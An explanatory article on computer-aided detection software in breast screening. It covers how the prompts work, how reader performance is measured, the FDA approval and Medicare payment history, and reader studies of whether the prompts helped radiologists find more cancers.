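# Computer-aided detection in radiology: how algorithmic prompts have affected readers since the 1990s

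## What the software does and how a reader's performance is measured

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software analyses a medical image and places marks, called prompts, on spots that may be abnormal. The reader, usually a radiologist or, in some countries, a trained radiographer, then judges each spot. The prompts affect the patient only through what the reader does after seeing them.

CAD first came into routine use in breast screening, after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a commercial system in 1998. Most studies of how readers respond to CAD have also been in breast screening.

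### Screening and its readers

Mammography is X-ray imaging of the breast. A screening programme invites women without symptoms for a mammogram at regular intervals, to find cancers while they are small. A standard examination has four images, two views of each breast. The reader either clears the examination or recalls the woman for more X-ray views, an ultrasound scan or a biopsy. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) point out in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* that fewer than one examination in a hundred contains a cancer. Readers therefore spend most of their day on normal images.

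In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each examination. Some European programmes use double reading, in which two people read each examination and a rule settles disagreements. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* (Hovda, Tsuruda and colleagues, 2020) describes the Norwegian version. Two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 or more from either sends the examination to a consensus meeting. Of the two British centres that Gilbert and colleagues studied, one recalled a woman if either reader wanted it, and the other recalled her if either reader gave a score of 3 or more and had the readers discuss scores of 2. Elsewhere a third reader or a panel decides, which is called arbitration.

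The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) for Second Look, an early CAD product, put the gain in sensitivity from double reading at 5 to 15% and noted that few practices did it. According to *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, most countries have not widely adopted double reading because of its cost and impracticality, and CAD is the common substitute.

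### Why readers miss cancers that are visible

Some cancers leave no trace on the mammogram, while others are visible, at least in hindsight. Hovda and colleagues had panels of radiologists review the previous screening images of 1,225 Norwegian women whose cancers were detected at a later screen. In 46% of cases the earlier images showed nothing at the site of the tumour, and in 32% they showed minor or non-specific signs. In the remaining 22% the panels thought the finding was obvious enough to have warranted a recall, although two radiologists had read the images at the time.

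Hindsight inflates such figures because the panels knew where the tumour was. A similar review, *In-depth Retrospective Review of Originally Negative Screening Mammograms*, found clearly visible tumours in 19% of earlier mammograms when reviewers had clinical information, and in 12% when they had only the images.

A reader can fail to see a tumour, or can see it and decide that it is harmless. Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine separated these failures by tracking radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* sets out the criteria. A miss was a search error if the eyes never came to rest on the nodule, and a recognition error if they rested within 2.8 degrees of it for less than 600 milliseconds. If they rested there longer, it was a decision error, meaning that the radiologist had examined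 the spot and dismissed it. About 30% of misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, report similar proportions from several other studies.

Readers can look at something without noticing it. Wu and Wolfe also recount an experiment in which 20 of 24 radiologists searching lung scans for nodules failed to notice a picture of a gorilla inserted into one of the scans, although their eyes had rested on it for an average of 329 milliseconds.

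These proportions suggest a limit to how much prompts can help. A plain prompt shows only a location, so it can help a reader find a tumour they never looked at, and perhaps one they looked at too briefly. It adds little for a reader who has already studied that spot and rejected it. If the chest X-ray figures also applied to mammography, even perfect prompts would address only a little over half of the misses.

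### How first-generation CAD works

First-generation CAD refers to the systems of about 1998 to 2016. Engineers chose in advance which image properties the software would measure, and a small classifier combined the measurements. Two examples are Second Look and ImageChecker. The FDA approved ImageChecker in 1998, and *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography* (Hardin, 1999) described it for an optical engineering newspaper.

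Mammograms were on film, so a technician first fed them through a laser scanner. ImageChecker's scanner produced an image about 6,000 pixels square at a resolution of 50 micrometres. Scanning added some noise. When the makers of a third system, MammoReader, scanned the same 60 cancer cases several times, the software repeated its earlier result for a given lesion in a given view about 93% of the time. (The figure comes from the FDA summary in Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK*, a database entry that is about MammoReader despite its title.) Digital mammography later made the scanner unnecessary.

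The software then picked out possible microcalcifications, which are tiny calcium deposits that show up as bright specks, and possible masses, which are larger pale patches. To find microcalcifications, Second Look applied a filter that intensified small bright points, then compared each point with the brightness around it. To find masses, it used a much coarser copy of the image and a filter that emphasised bright, roughly round regions.

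The software then measured features, which FDA defines in its 2022 guidance for developers as quantities that characterise an image, a region or a pixel. For specks, the features included shape and spacing. Second Look accepted a cluster only if it held more than three specks, each within 3 millimetres of another. ImageChecker required three or more in an area about 2.5 millimetres wide. For masses, the software measured size, outline and spicules, which are thin lines radiating from a centre and a sign that cancer is more likely.

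A classifier turned the measurements into a score. In a simple version the score is a weighted sum,

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ,

where each x is a feature and each w is its weight. Developers set the weights by training, which means running the software on mammograms whose outcome they know and adjusting the weights until the scores separate cancers from normal tissue. ImageChecker used a neural network trained on hundreds of mammograms. Second Look also compared each candidate with all the other candidates from the same woman before passing on the most suspicious ones.

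The software placed a prompt wherever the score exceeded a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but produces more false prompts. Gilbert and colleagues set ImageChecker to detect about 85% of masses and 98% of calcifications. At those settings it produced 1.5 false mass prompts and 1.0 false calcification prompts per four-film examination, and 64% of normal examinations had at least one prompt.

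The software was thus better at detecting calcifications, where readers needed less help. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* reports that only 15 to 20% of the cancers detected by screening appear as microcalcifications. It puts the sensitivity of CAD for other signs of cancer at 75 to 89%, and in some cases as low as 50%. Gilbert and colleagues note that readers also overlook masses more often than calcifications.

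In the last step, the software displayed its prompts. ImageChecker showed small copies of the films on two monitors above the light box, with a triangle over each suspicious cluster and an asterisk over each suspicious mass. Later versions drew larger symbols for higher scores. Second Look printed its results on paper and marked suspicious spots with rectangles and ellipses. The displays did not show why the software had marked a spot.

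### Read first, then look at the prompts

FDA approved these systems for use after the radiologist's own first reading. The 1998 record for ImageChecker, in FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database, describes a system that draws the radiologist's attention to regions "after the initial reading" to reduce oversights. Under the more detailed instructions for Second Look, the radiologist reads the films in the usual way and decides whether the woman needs further tests before turning to the printout. The radiologist then looks back at the original films wherever there is a prompt. If there are no prompts, the reading is over. The decision must rest on the films, never on the printout. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* adds that a radiologist must not drop a finding because the software placed no prompt on it.

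This order is called sequential reading. Because the reader keeps every recall from the first look, the prompts can only add recalls, so sensitivity cannot fall and specificity cannot rise. This is consistent with FDA's statement that Second Look, "when used as labeled", does not increase the potential for missed lesions. But the reasoning assumes that the first look is as careful as it would have been without the software. It no longer holds if the reader hurries because prompts will follow, or dismisses a doubtful finding because the software did not mark it.

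In concurrent reading, the reader sees the prompts from the start, so there is no record of what they would have decided alone. For that reason, FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends testing concurrent systems in two sessions, one with the software and one without, at least four weeks apart so that readers do not remember the cases.

First-generation CAD helped readers only with finding a spot, which is a separate task from judging it. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, state that its designers did not intend it to help readers interpret or classify what they found. US regulation also separates these tasks. Detection software directs attention to part of an image, while diagnostic software also assesses, for example, how likely a lesion is to be cancer.

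Deep-learning systems often both mark suspicious findings and score them, and they usually give a risk score for the whole examination. They are large neural networks that learn features from many images, whereas engineers had to specify the features by hand for earlier systems. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a radiologist on a busy day read a mammogram as normal. The software then marked a faint asymmetry and gave it a 38% likelihood of malignancy, and a biopsy found cancer. According to Innolitics, MammoScreen 4, which FDA cleared in July 2025, scores each finding, each breast and the whole examination, and can take earlier mammograms into account. It is a concurrent aid, so radiologists can see its results during their first reading instead of only afterwards. A score also gives readers a reason to reconsider a finding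 they have dismissed, which the older triangle marks without scores did not.

### Measuring a reader

Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and 5 of them have cancer. The reader recalls 84 women, 4 with cancer and 80 without. That number of false recalls is close to what Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, recorded in US practice between 2003 and 2009. The usual measures are these:

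| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls | 4 of 5 = 80% |
| Specificity | Share of women without cancer whom the reader does not recall | 915 of 995 = 92% |
| Recall rate | Share of all women whom the reader recalls | 84 of 1,000 = 8.4% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of recalled women who have cancer | 4 of 84 = 4.8% |
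| Cancer detection rate | Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4 |
| Interval cancer rate | Cancers diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due, per 1,000 examinations | 1, if the missed cancer surfaces in time |

Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common cancer is. On a test set of 60 examinations, half of them with cancer, the same reader with the same sensitivity and specificity would recall 24 women with cancer and two or three without. Positive predictive value would rise from about 5% to about 90%, with no change in skill. Researchers call such a test set an enriched case set. Enrichment can also change how readers behave, and FDA warns that they are likely to perform differently on an enriched set than in the clinic.

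Measured sensitivity depends on how long women are followed, because nobody knows about a missed cancer until it surfaces. Lehman and colleagues followed women for 12 months or until their next screen, whichever came first. British programmes screen every three years, so a missed cancer has longer to appear, which makes sensitivities from different countries hard to compare. In the sample that Gilbert and colleagues drew from 1996, the original readers detected 85 cancers. Another 7 surfaced within a year, and 42 more in the second and third years. The same readings therefore had a sensitivity of 92% (85 out of 92) with one year of follow-up and 63% (85 out of 134) with three. Some of the later cancers were probably invisible in 1996, and neither figure includes a further 96 cancers found at the next screen.

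Sensitivity means something different for software than for a reader. Alberdi and colleagues define a reader's sensitivity as the share of cancers recalled, and the software's as the share of cancers on which it correctly places a prompt. The software's specificity is the share of normal cases with no prompt. ImageChecker had a sensitivity of around 90% in one early evaluation, a higher figure than many radiologists achieve. But its specificity was between 23 and 41% in the test sets of a British trial, which means it put prompts on most normal cases, and no clinic could recall every woman with a prompt.

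Readers also differ in how readily they recall women for further tests. A reader who becomes more cautious will recall more women, find more cancers and raise more false alarms, without getting better at telling cancer from normal tissue. Researchers use the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to separate caution from skill. Readers rate their suspicion of each case on a scale, and researchers calculate sensitivity and specificity at every cut-off. The curve plots sensitivity against 1 minus specificity, which is the share of women without cancer who are recalled.

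In the example, suppose the reader catches 3 cancers with 30 false recalls at a strict cut-off, 4 with 80 at the middle one, and all 5 with 300 at a lax one. The points on the curve are then roughly (3%, 60%), (8%, 80%) and (30%, 100%). Joining them with straight lines from the bottom left corner to the top right gives an area under the curve of 0.94. An area of 1 means perfect performance, and 0.5 is what guessing would give. The area is also the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen woman without it, counting ties as half.

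A reader's ROC curve rises if prompts help the reader tell patients with disease from those without it, but prompts that only make the reader more willing to recall patients move the reader along the same curve. The FDA recommends including a summary of the ROC curve in the main analysis when testing CAD and reporting sensitivity and specificity alongside it, because the area under the curve averages over cut-offs that no clinic would use.

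### How many false prompts for one more cancer

First-generation CAD would add about 2,000 prompts for the 1,000 women, based on the average of 2.06 per case that Alberdi and colleagues cite for ImageChecker. The reader has already found 4 of the 5 cancers, so prompts on those change nothing. At most one prompt marks the cancer that the reader missed, or two if the software marks it in both views. Almost all the others lie on healthy tissue.

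Lehman and colleagues reached a similar figure by taking the most optimistic view of CAD, that it raises sensitivity by 20%. A reader who finds 4 or 5 cancers per 1,000 women would then find 5 or 6. They estimated that the software would produce between 2,000 and 4,000 false prompts for each extra cancer found. Other published rates fall within that range. The settings in the study by Gilbert and colleagues imply about 2,500 false prompts per 1,000 women, and MammoReader's average of 3.32 per cancer-free examination implies about 3,300.

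Even so, the estimate assumes that the software places a prompt on the missed cancer and that the reader acts on it. Cancers that people miss tend to be hard for software to detect too. Second Look correctly prompted 85% of 930 cancers that screening had detected, but only 63% of 177 that earlier readers had overlooked. FDA's summary allowed for readers who would look at a correct prompt and still disagree, and estimated that the software would have helped readers detect at least 80 of the 177, or 45%. At that rate, with one miss per 1,000 women and two prompts per examination, finding one extra cancer takes about 4,400 prompts. The summary treats 45% as a worst case, so the true number of prompts was probably lower.

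How much harm false prompts do in practice depends on how well readers dismiss them. Suppose the reader in the example accepts the one useful prompt and wrongly follows 1% of the false ones, each on a different woman. The reader now recalls 5 women with cancer and 100 without, so positive predictive value is 5 out of 105, or 4.8%, the same as before. Following more than 1% of the false prompts would lower it. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* reports that radiologists in a clinical study by Freer and Ulissey rejected 97.4% of all prompts. However, the prompts they accepted must include some on findings they had already decided to recall.

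Dismissing a prompt is usually quick. Radiologists who tried Second Look on 3,946 examinations estimated that, in 92% of the examinations, it added no more than 20% to their reading time. Dismissing prompts takes practice, though. Gilbert and colleagues trained their readers for two months and lowered the share of cancers in the practice sets from 25% to 5%, so that the readers would get used to prompts that are nearly always wrong.

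## How CAD was approved, paid for and adopted

### From a university laboratory to a product

Research on CAD began in the early 1980s. In 1982 Kunio Doi and others at the University of Chicago published a study of CAD on mammograms, which they digitised with a Fuji drum scanner. Looking back in March 2002, the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported that computers of the time could not digitise films well enough for proper analysis, or fast enough for a breast clinic.

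R2 Technology, a company in Los Altos, California, started in 1993 to market the Chicago technology. Its product, ImageChecker, went on sale first in Europe, in early 1997, at a list price of about $150,000. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 Technology begins European sales of computer-aided mammography device* (1997), European law treated the system as a class I device, which R2 could certify itself.

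In the United States, R2 chose premarket approval, FDA's most demanding route, which requires a company to show that its device is safe and effective. The easier route, 510(k) clearance, requires proof that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. R2's chairman, Bob Wang, saw an advantage in premarket approval, although it was slower, because rivals would then have to take the same route.

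### What FDA accepted as proof

R2, the manufacturer of ImageChecker, applied for FDA approval in December 1997. FDA's radiology advisory panel endorsed the system unanimously (*R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*, in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet), and FDA approved it on 26 June 1998. FDA (1998) announced that ImageChecker had improved radiologists' detection rate from about 80 to almost 88 of every 100 cancers. The evidence came from R2's own studies of more than 40,000 mammograms.

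That was a large gain for software that shows only locations. The FDA estimated that radiologists overlook about half of the 20 cancers they miss, and that the other half look benign. If prompts help mainly with the overlooked cancers, readers using ImageChecker would have to catch almost 8 of those 10 to produce that gain.

FDA approved Second Look in January 2002. According to FDA's summary, the maker had to show that the software could reduce misses without sending many more women for further tests. FDA accepted an estimate, drawn from the test on 177 overlooked cancers, that Second Look would cut misses by at least 26%. The ten radiologists who tried it on 3,946 examinations referred 16.6% of the women for further tests before seeing the prompts and 17.2% afterwards, an increase of 20 women. The summary does not report how many of those 20 had cancer.

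The FDA therefore approved Second Look based on an estimate of its benefit and a measurement of its drawbacks. It did not consult its advisory panel, saying the data largely duplicated what the panel had already reviewed.

### Competitors and the first lung products

R2 was the only company selling mammography CAD in the US for about three and a half years. Innolitics dates MammoReader's approval to 15 January 2002, two weeks before Second Look's. Another competitor, Scanis, was selling its system in Europe at the end of 2001 while it waited for FDA approval, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *More CAD firms reach market as prospects for adoption grow* (2001). Later entrants included Kodak in 2004, VuCOMP in 2012 and Parascript in 2013.

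In 2001, FDA extended ImageChecker's approval to diagnostic mammograms, which doctors order to investigate a symptom or an earlier finding. Hologic, a maker of mammography machines, agreed in 2003 to combine R2's software with its digital mammography system, and Diagnostic Imaging's *CAD stands poised to expand* reported FDA's approval of that version the following year. The early products ended up with fewer owners. FDA's database now lists Hologic as the applicant for ImageChecker, and Innolitics' *M-VU ALGORITHM ENGINE* lists iCAD for both Second Look and MammoReader.

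The first lung product was Deus Technologies' RapidScreen RS-2000, which FDA approved in July 2001 to mark possible nodules 9 to 30 millimetres across on frontal chest X-rays. The company sold only a handful. R2 followed with software for CT scans. FDA's *ImageChecker® CT CAD Software System* (2004) describes it as an aid for radiologists who have already reviewed the images. In February 2004, the advisory panel asked for a study of how well the product worked once on the market, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2 CAD Panel Conditions*, and FDA approved it that July. Colon products took longer, and in 2002 developers were still only interested in colon cancer screening as a possible application.

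### Medicare begins to pay

Cost was an obstacle from the start. ImageChecker listed at $179,500 in the United States in 1998. Edward Sickles, who headed breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, called it "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist" in Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998).

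Congress then required Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, to cover CAD from 2001. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, raised the payment for screening CAD to $17.74 per examination from January 2002, on top of the fee for the mammogram. CAD also received its own billing code.

Most of the money was for the equipment. AuntMinnie reported a technical fee of $14.48 and a professional fee of $3.26 for the radiologist's extra work. Since April 2001, the total had risen 18% and the technical fee 45%, which implies that the technical fee had risen from about $10 while the professional fee had fallen from about $5.

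Clinics and vendors told AuntMinnie that a centre needed 15 to 20 mammograms a day to break even. At the Medicare rate, 15 a day for 250 days would bring in about $67,000 a year, enough to cover a $190,000 system in about three years, ignoring running costs. A centre reading 100 a day would take in more than $440,000 a year.

Some clinics charged patients whose insurance did not cover CAD. Foster & Gross, a small imaging centre in New Jersey, bought two units for about $350,000 in 2001 and asked women without coverage for $39 each. After six months it reported a return of $63,000. Timothy Freer, who had run a clinical study with Michael Ulissey in which radiologists detected almost 20% more cancers with CAD, charged $20 at his centre in Texas and refunded it if the insurer paid. He hoped to drop the charge if payments under the new code remained steady.

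### From under 5% to most US mammograms

CAD spread quickly after 2002. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) counted Medicare claims from 2004 to 2008. Over those years, screening mammograms increased by only 2%, but those read with CAD increased by 91%, from 2.3 million to 4.3 million. Lehman and colleagues give figures for the years before and after. Their latest figures come from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, which pools records from several US mammography registries.

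| Year | Group of screening mammograms | Share read with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | United States | Under 5% |
| 2004 | Medicare | 39% |
| 2008 | Medicare | 74% |
| 2012 | Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium | 83% |

The rows cover different groups of women, so they show the direction of change better than its exact pace. The 2012 figure also counts only CAD used on digital mammograms, not film. In the Medicare data, private offices used CAD for 81% of screening mammograms in 2008, and hospitals used it for 70%. CAD use on diagnostic mammograms rose from 20% in 2004 to 50% in 2008.

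The timing suggests that payment strongly affected adoption. FDA approved ImageChecker in 1998, but few clinics used CAD until Medicare paid for it. RapidScreen's sales also suggest this. Medicare had no billing code for CAD on chest X-rays, and the product hardly sold, although Diagnostic Imaging notes that it also did not work with the standard format for digital medical images. But other things changed in 2002 too, as two competitors entered the market that January and digital mammography was starting to remove the need for a film scanner.

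Some radiologists also expected CAD to become hard to refuse. Peter Shile, of a breast centre in Illinois, told AuntMinnie that as evidence of CAD's benefits grew, working without it would become as hard to justify as reading films without a magnifying glass. The article linked this to a growing risk of lawsuits.

In 2005 the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the US government on health, called for more evidence on CAD, which clinics were already using for more than a third of Medicare screening mammograms. Lehman and colleagues later estimated that CAD cost over $400 million a year. Medicare probably paid the smaller part. At the 2002 rate, CAD for the 5.2 million screening and diagnostic examinations in the 2008 claims would have cost about $91 million, so most of the total must have come from other payers or from higher fees.

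Lehman and colleagues found in 2015 that CAD brought no benefit in US practice. But a 2016 survey of mammography facilities, which followed earlier rounds in 2008 and 2011, found that use continued "unabated", according to HospiMedica's *Computer-Aided Detection Overused in Mammography Screening* (2017). Medicare stopped paying separately for CAD in 2017, when new billing codes for mammography included it in the price of the examination.

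### Why European programmes adopted less

R2 expected Europe to be a good market, especially Scandinavia, where women were more likely to attend screening. Regulations allowed the company to sell in Europe more than a year before it could in the United States, but by July 1998 it had placed only about six systems there.

Double reading probably explains much of the difference. A US clinic with one reader per mammogram could justify CAD if it was better than no second look. A programme that already had two readers could add the software to both, at extra cost and with fewer missed cancers left to find, or use it to replace one of them. Replacing a reader would save a radiologist's time, but one reader with CAD would have to do as well as two readers. R2 knew that this was the comparison that mattered in Europe, and its first completed trial there, at the University of Nijmegen in the Netherlands,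 tested one radiologist with ImageChecker against two radiologists.

Dartmouth's *Radiologists increasingly use computer-aided detection for mammography interpretation* suggests that CAD was spreading in the United States because it brought in extra payment, while double reading took more of radiologists' time.

### FDA moves CAD to an easier route

The early CAD products were in class III, the strictest of FDA's three regulatory classes for medical devices. *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), an FDA final order that took effect on 21 February 2020, moved them to class II. The change covered detection software for mammograms, breast ultrasound, lung nodules on X-rays and tooth decay on X-rays. New products then needed 510(k) clearance instead of premarket approval.

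For every product, the order also requires the company to describe its algorithms and submit test results showing that the device improves readers' performance when they use it as instructed. The tests can be reader studies, side-by-side comparisons or tests of the software alone, "as applicable", so the order does not always require a reader study. The label must describe the intended way of reading, the training users need and the situations in which the software may fail.

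One commenter had asked FDA to require data from clinical use, periodic retraining of readers and routine quality checks. FDA refused all three. It argued that it had received no reports of problems with these devices in the previous ten years and had not required postmarket studies in nearly 20 years of regulating them. (It had, however, approved a protocol for a post-approval study of ImageChecker in February 1999, according to *P970058 S003*, a copy of an FDA record.)

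The lack of reports is weak evidence that the software helps. A clinic can report a system that breaks down, but when a reader misses a cancer that the software also missed, the device does not appear to have malfunctioned. Lehman and colleagues could detect a lack of benefit because their registry data linked hundreds of thousands of readings to later cancer diagnoses.

### Review and payment in late 2026

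Detection software still needs FDA clearance. In October 2025 Harrison.ai petitioned for a partial exemption from 510(k) review for software that detects, diagnoses or triages findings on medical images. The exemption would have let a manufacturer that already held a clearance release further products without a new review, if it monitored them after release and met other conditions. The company argued that regulation was keeping useful AI out of US radiology during a national shortage of radiologists.

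FDA denied the petition for a 510(k) exemption on 1 April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that most of the more than 45 comments FDA received opposed the petition. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, one reason for the denial was that, over several years, FDA had put on hold every application it eventually cleared under one CAD product code, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of these applications came from companies that already had an authorised CAD product, so experience did not guarantee good testing.

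FDA also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists would readily notice if a change to the software made it less safe or effective. In breast screening, a doctor often cannot tell a correct prompt from a false one without a biopsy, and may find out which it was only after a misdiagnosis. The same reasoning casts doubt on FDA's 2020 argument, which treated the lack of problem reports as a reason not to require data from clinical use.

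FDA pointed companies to predetermined change control plans instead of granting an exemption. These plans let companies agree future software changes with the agency in advance. FDA has been more permissive with decision-support software. Mondaq's *FDA Loosens The Reins* describes guidance from January 2026 that lets more of this software reach the market without review. Companies still use the 510(k) route heavily for radiology AI, with at least 255 clearances in 2025. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that DeepHealth announced clearance in September 2026 for chest X-ray detection software built on a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks.

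Payment is harder to get than it was in 2002. CMS is reluctant to pay for add-on detection software partly because a new payment might duplicate existing billing codes for finding nodules, according to the radiologist Lauren Nicola in Diagnostic Imaging's *Why CMS Won't Pay for AI Lung Nodule Detection on CT* (2026). CMS has been more willing to pay for triage software, which helps hospitals deal with urgent cases first. In August 2026 Aidoc announced that Medicare would make an add-on payment for hospital inpatients when Aidoc's software checks their CT scans for a range of acute conditions (Imaging Technology News, *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model*, 2026).

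Broader payment for clinical AI is under discussion. CMS proposed a temporary category called "Software as a Medical Service" in its outpatient payment rule for 2027. It released the final rule on 4 November 2026, but National Law Review's *2027 OPPS Final Rule* does not list the category among the key developments, so it is unclear whether CMS adopted it. The American Medical Association, which maintains the billing codes, has separately proposed codes for analyses that algorithms produce without a physician's involvement at the point of care, according to National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition*. Those codes would not obviously cover prompts that a radiologist has to review.

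## Reader studies on archived images

Researchers first tested CAD on stored images from patients whose outcomes they already knew. Readers interpret the images with and without prompts, and researchers compare the two sets of decisions. No patient's care depends on these readings, so dozens of people can read the same images, and researchers can test software that no regulator has approved.

These studies nearly always use an enriched case set, because cancer is rare in ordinary screening. At 5 cancers per 1,000 women, a reader would have to interpret 12,000 examinations to see 60 cancers. Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, included 60 cancers in a set of 180 examinations. Selection can also remove awkward cases. For the reader test in *Development and performance evaluation of a deep learning lung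 nodule detection system* (2022), researchers picked 100 chest CT scans, half with nodules in the original report. They excluded three scans with more than ten nodules, then drew 30 with nodules and 10 without from the rest.

Some studies use sequential reading in a single sitting, while others hold separate sessions with and without prompts. If the session with prompts always comes second, practice or memory may explain part of any improvement. Taylor and colleagues dealt with this by randomising the order separately for each reader.

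Researchers must also decide how to score a reader who first suspects a spot, then drops the suspicion when no prompt appears there. The instructions for first-generation CAD forbade this, so some researchers ignore such reversals. Others score the reader's final decision. The choice can determine whether CAD appears to help.

### Early results and the missed-cancer studies

In 1990 Chan and colleagues published an ROC study of software that detected clustered microcalcifications. Radiologists read mammograms under conditions that simulated the fast pace of screening, and the software significantly improved their accuracy. Reducing the number of false prompts seemed to improve it further, but the difference was not statistically significant. The task suited the software because it was best at detecting microcalcifications and because hurried readers make more errors that prompts can correct.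 Nishikawa (1995), from the same laboratory, described a planned workstation that would give radiologists a new kind of "second opinion".

In 2000, Linda Warren Burhenne and colleagues published the study behind ImageChecker's approval. They collected the earlier mammograms of 427 women whose cancers were found at a later screen. Panels of radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms blind and judged that 115 had warranted recall. ImageChecker placed a correct prompt on 89 of the 115 (77%), and the researchers concluded that CAD could have reduced missed cancers by 77%. They also compared the recall rates of 14 radiologists before and after their clinics installed the system, and found no significant change (8.3% and 7.6%). They did not test whether those radiologists detected more cancers.

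The 77% figure depends on the assumption that a radiologist would have acted on every correct prompt. The FDA may have made the same assumption when it announced a gain of almost 8 cancers in every 100, since it thought radiologists overlook 10 in every 100, and 77% of 10 is 7.7.

The evidence for Second Look was similar. In *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (2003), three radiologists reviewed 377 mammograms that other radiologists had cleared 9 to 24 months before a cancer diagnosis. They recommended further tests in 313 cases, or 83%, but the spot that concerned them matched the later cancer in only 177. These appear to be the 177 overlooked cancers in the FDA's summary. Screening clinics recall a much smaller share of women, so the reviewers were reading far more suspiciously than radiologists do in routine screening.

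Publicity often failed to distinguish the cancers that software marks from those that readers detect. *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate*, a 2004 press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), described a study in which CAD, run on old mammograms, correctly identified 71% of the cancers that two readers had missed. That figure measures the software's performance, and readers would have to accept its prompts for the detection rate to rise.

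*Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* (2012) objects that two earlier studies did not test how radiologists would respond to the software's prompts. The studies used chest X-rays on which radiologists had overlooked lung tumours, and the software detected 35% of the tumours in one study and 47% in the other. Because neither study had radiologists read the images with the prompts, neither could show how many correct prompts they would have accepted or how many false ones they would have followed.

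### Mammography readers with and without prompts

Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, had 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms from Florence that the original readers had cleared. Within two years of being cleared, 31 of the women developed cancer. Reviewers classed 11 of these cases as false negatives, with an abnormality that was clear even to someone who did not know where the tumour was. The other 20 showed only minimal signs, which are easier to see in hindsight. The radiologists read the set alone, then again one to two weeks later with prompts on paper printouts.

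Sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and recalls among women without cancer rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. Together, the 19 radiologists made 58 more correct recalls and 118 more false ones. Seventeen of them caught more cancers, and all 19 recalled more women without cancer.

Ciatto and colleagues kept every recall from the first session, whatever the radiologist decided in the second, and added only new recalls for something the software had prompted. On the 16 cancers that the software failed to prompt, the radiologists had reported suspicion 77 times when reading alone and 31 times with the printouts, a loss of 46. If the researchers had counted those second answers, there would have been at most 190 + 58 − 46 = 202 correct recalls in 589 readings, or 34%, and nearly all of the ten-point gain would have disappeared.

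Some of those reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, because readers change their minds between sessions even without software. Ciatto and colleagues acknowledged that the absence of a prompt might also have led radiologists to dismiss correct suspicions. Taplin's group later reported this effect in a larger study, according to Patient Care Online. The scoring rule also exaggerated the harm, because it ignored false recalls that the radiologists dropped in the second session.

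The researchers also used the Florence data to compare CAD with double reading. They paired the radiologists' unaided readings in all 171 possible combinations and counted a recall if either radiologist wanted one. These simulated pairs had a sensitivity of 46.1% and recalled 26.1% of healthy women. The results for one radiologist with CAD were therefore close to those for two without it, although the scoring rule favoured CAD here too.

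Taylor and colleagues found no such gain in Britain. Their first experiment had 50 readers: 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians. Its 180 cases included 40 cancers that screening had detected and 20 interval cancers that the original readers had missed. Sensitivity was the same with and without ImageChecker (95% confidence interval 76 to 80% in both conditions), and specificity barely changed. Alberdi and colleagues explain that the trial was meant to test whether less qualified readers with CAD could replace a radiologist as second reader. The radiographers' sensitivity did not improve either.

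Taylor and colleagues then ran a second experiment that was easier for the software. Each of the 44 cancers had previously been missed by a reader, and the researchers gave preference to cancers that ImageChecker prompted. The 35 readers' sensitivity rose from 78% to 81%, a gain of little more than one cancer per reader. The confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.3 percentage points to a gain of 6.4.

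Even without prompts, these readers detected 78% of cancers that an earlier reader had missed. The same reader, or another, would often catch a missed cancer on a different day, so the software has less to add than the missed-cancer studies implied. Taylor and colleagues suggested three reasons for the weak effect: there were too many false prompts, the software detected subtle cancers poorly, and a prompt does not help a reader decide what a lesion is. Later re-analyses examined whether the average concealed gains for some readers and losses for others.

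Fiona Gilbert's team came closer to real screening by using a much larger and less enriched set. *CAD boosts single reading of mammograms* (Ridley, 2006) describes how eight radiologists, each working alone with ImageChecker, reread 10,267 mammograms from 1996, and how the team compared their decisions with the original double reading. Of 230 women whose cancer was found at that screen, in the three years after it or at the next screen, a single reader with CAD recalled 49.1% and the original pairs 42.6%, a relative difference of 15%. The overall recall rate was 8.6% with CAD and 6.5% with double reading, a relative difference of 32%.

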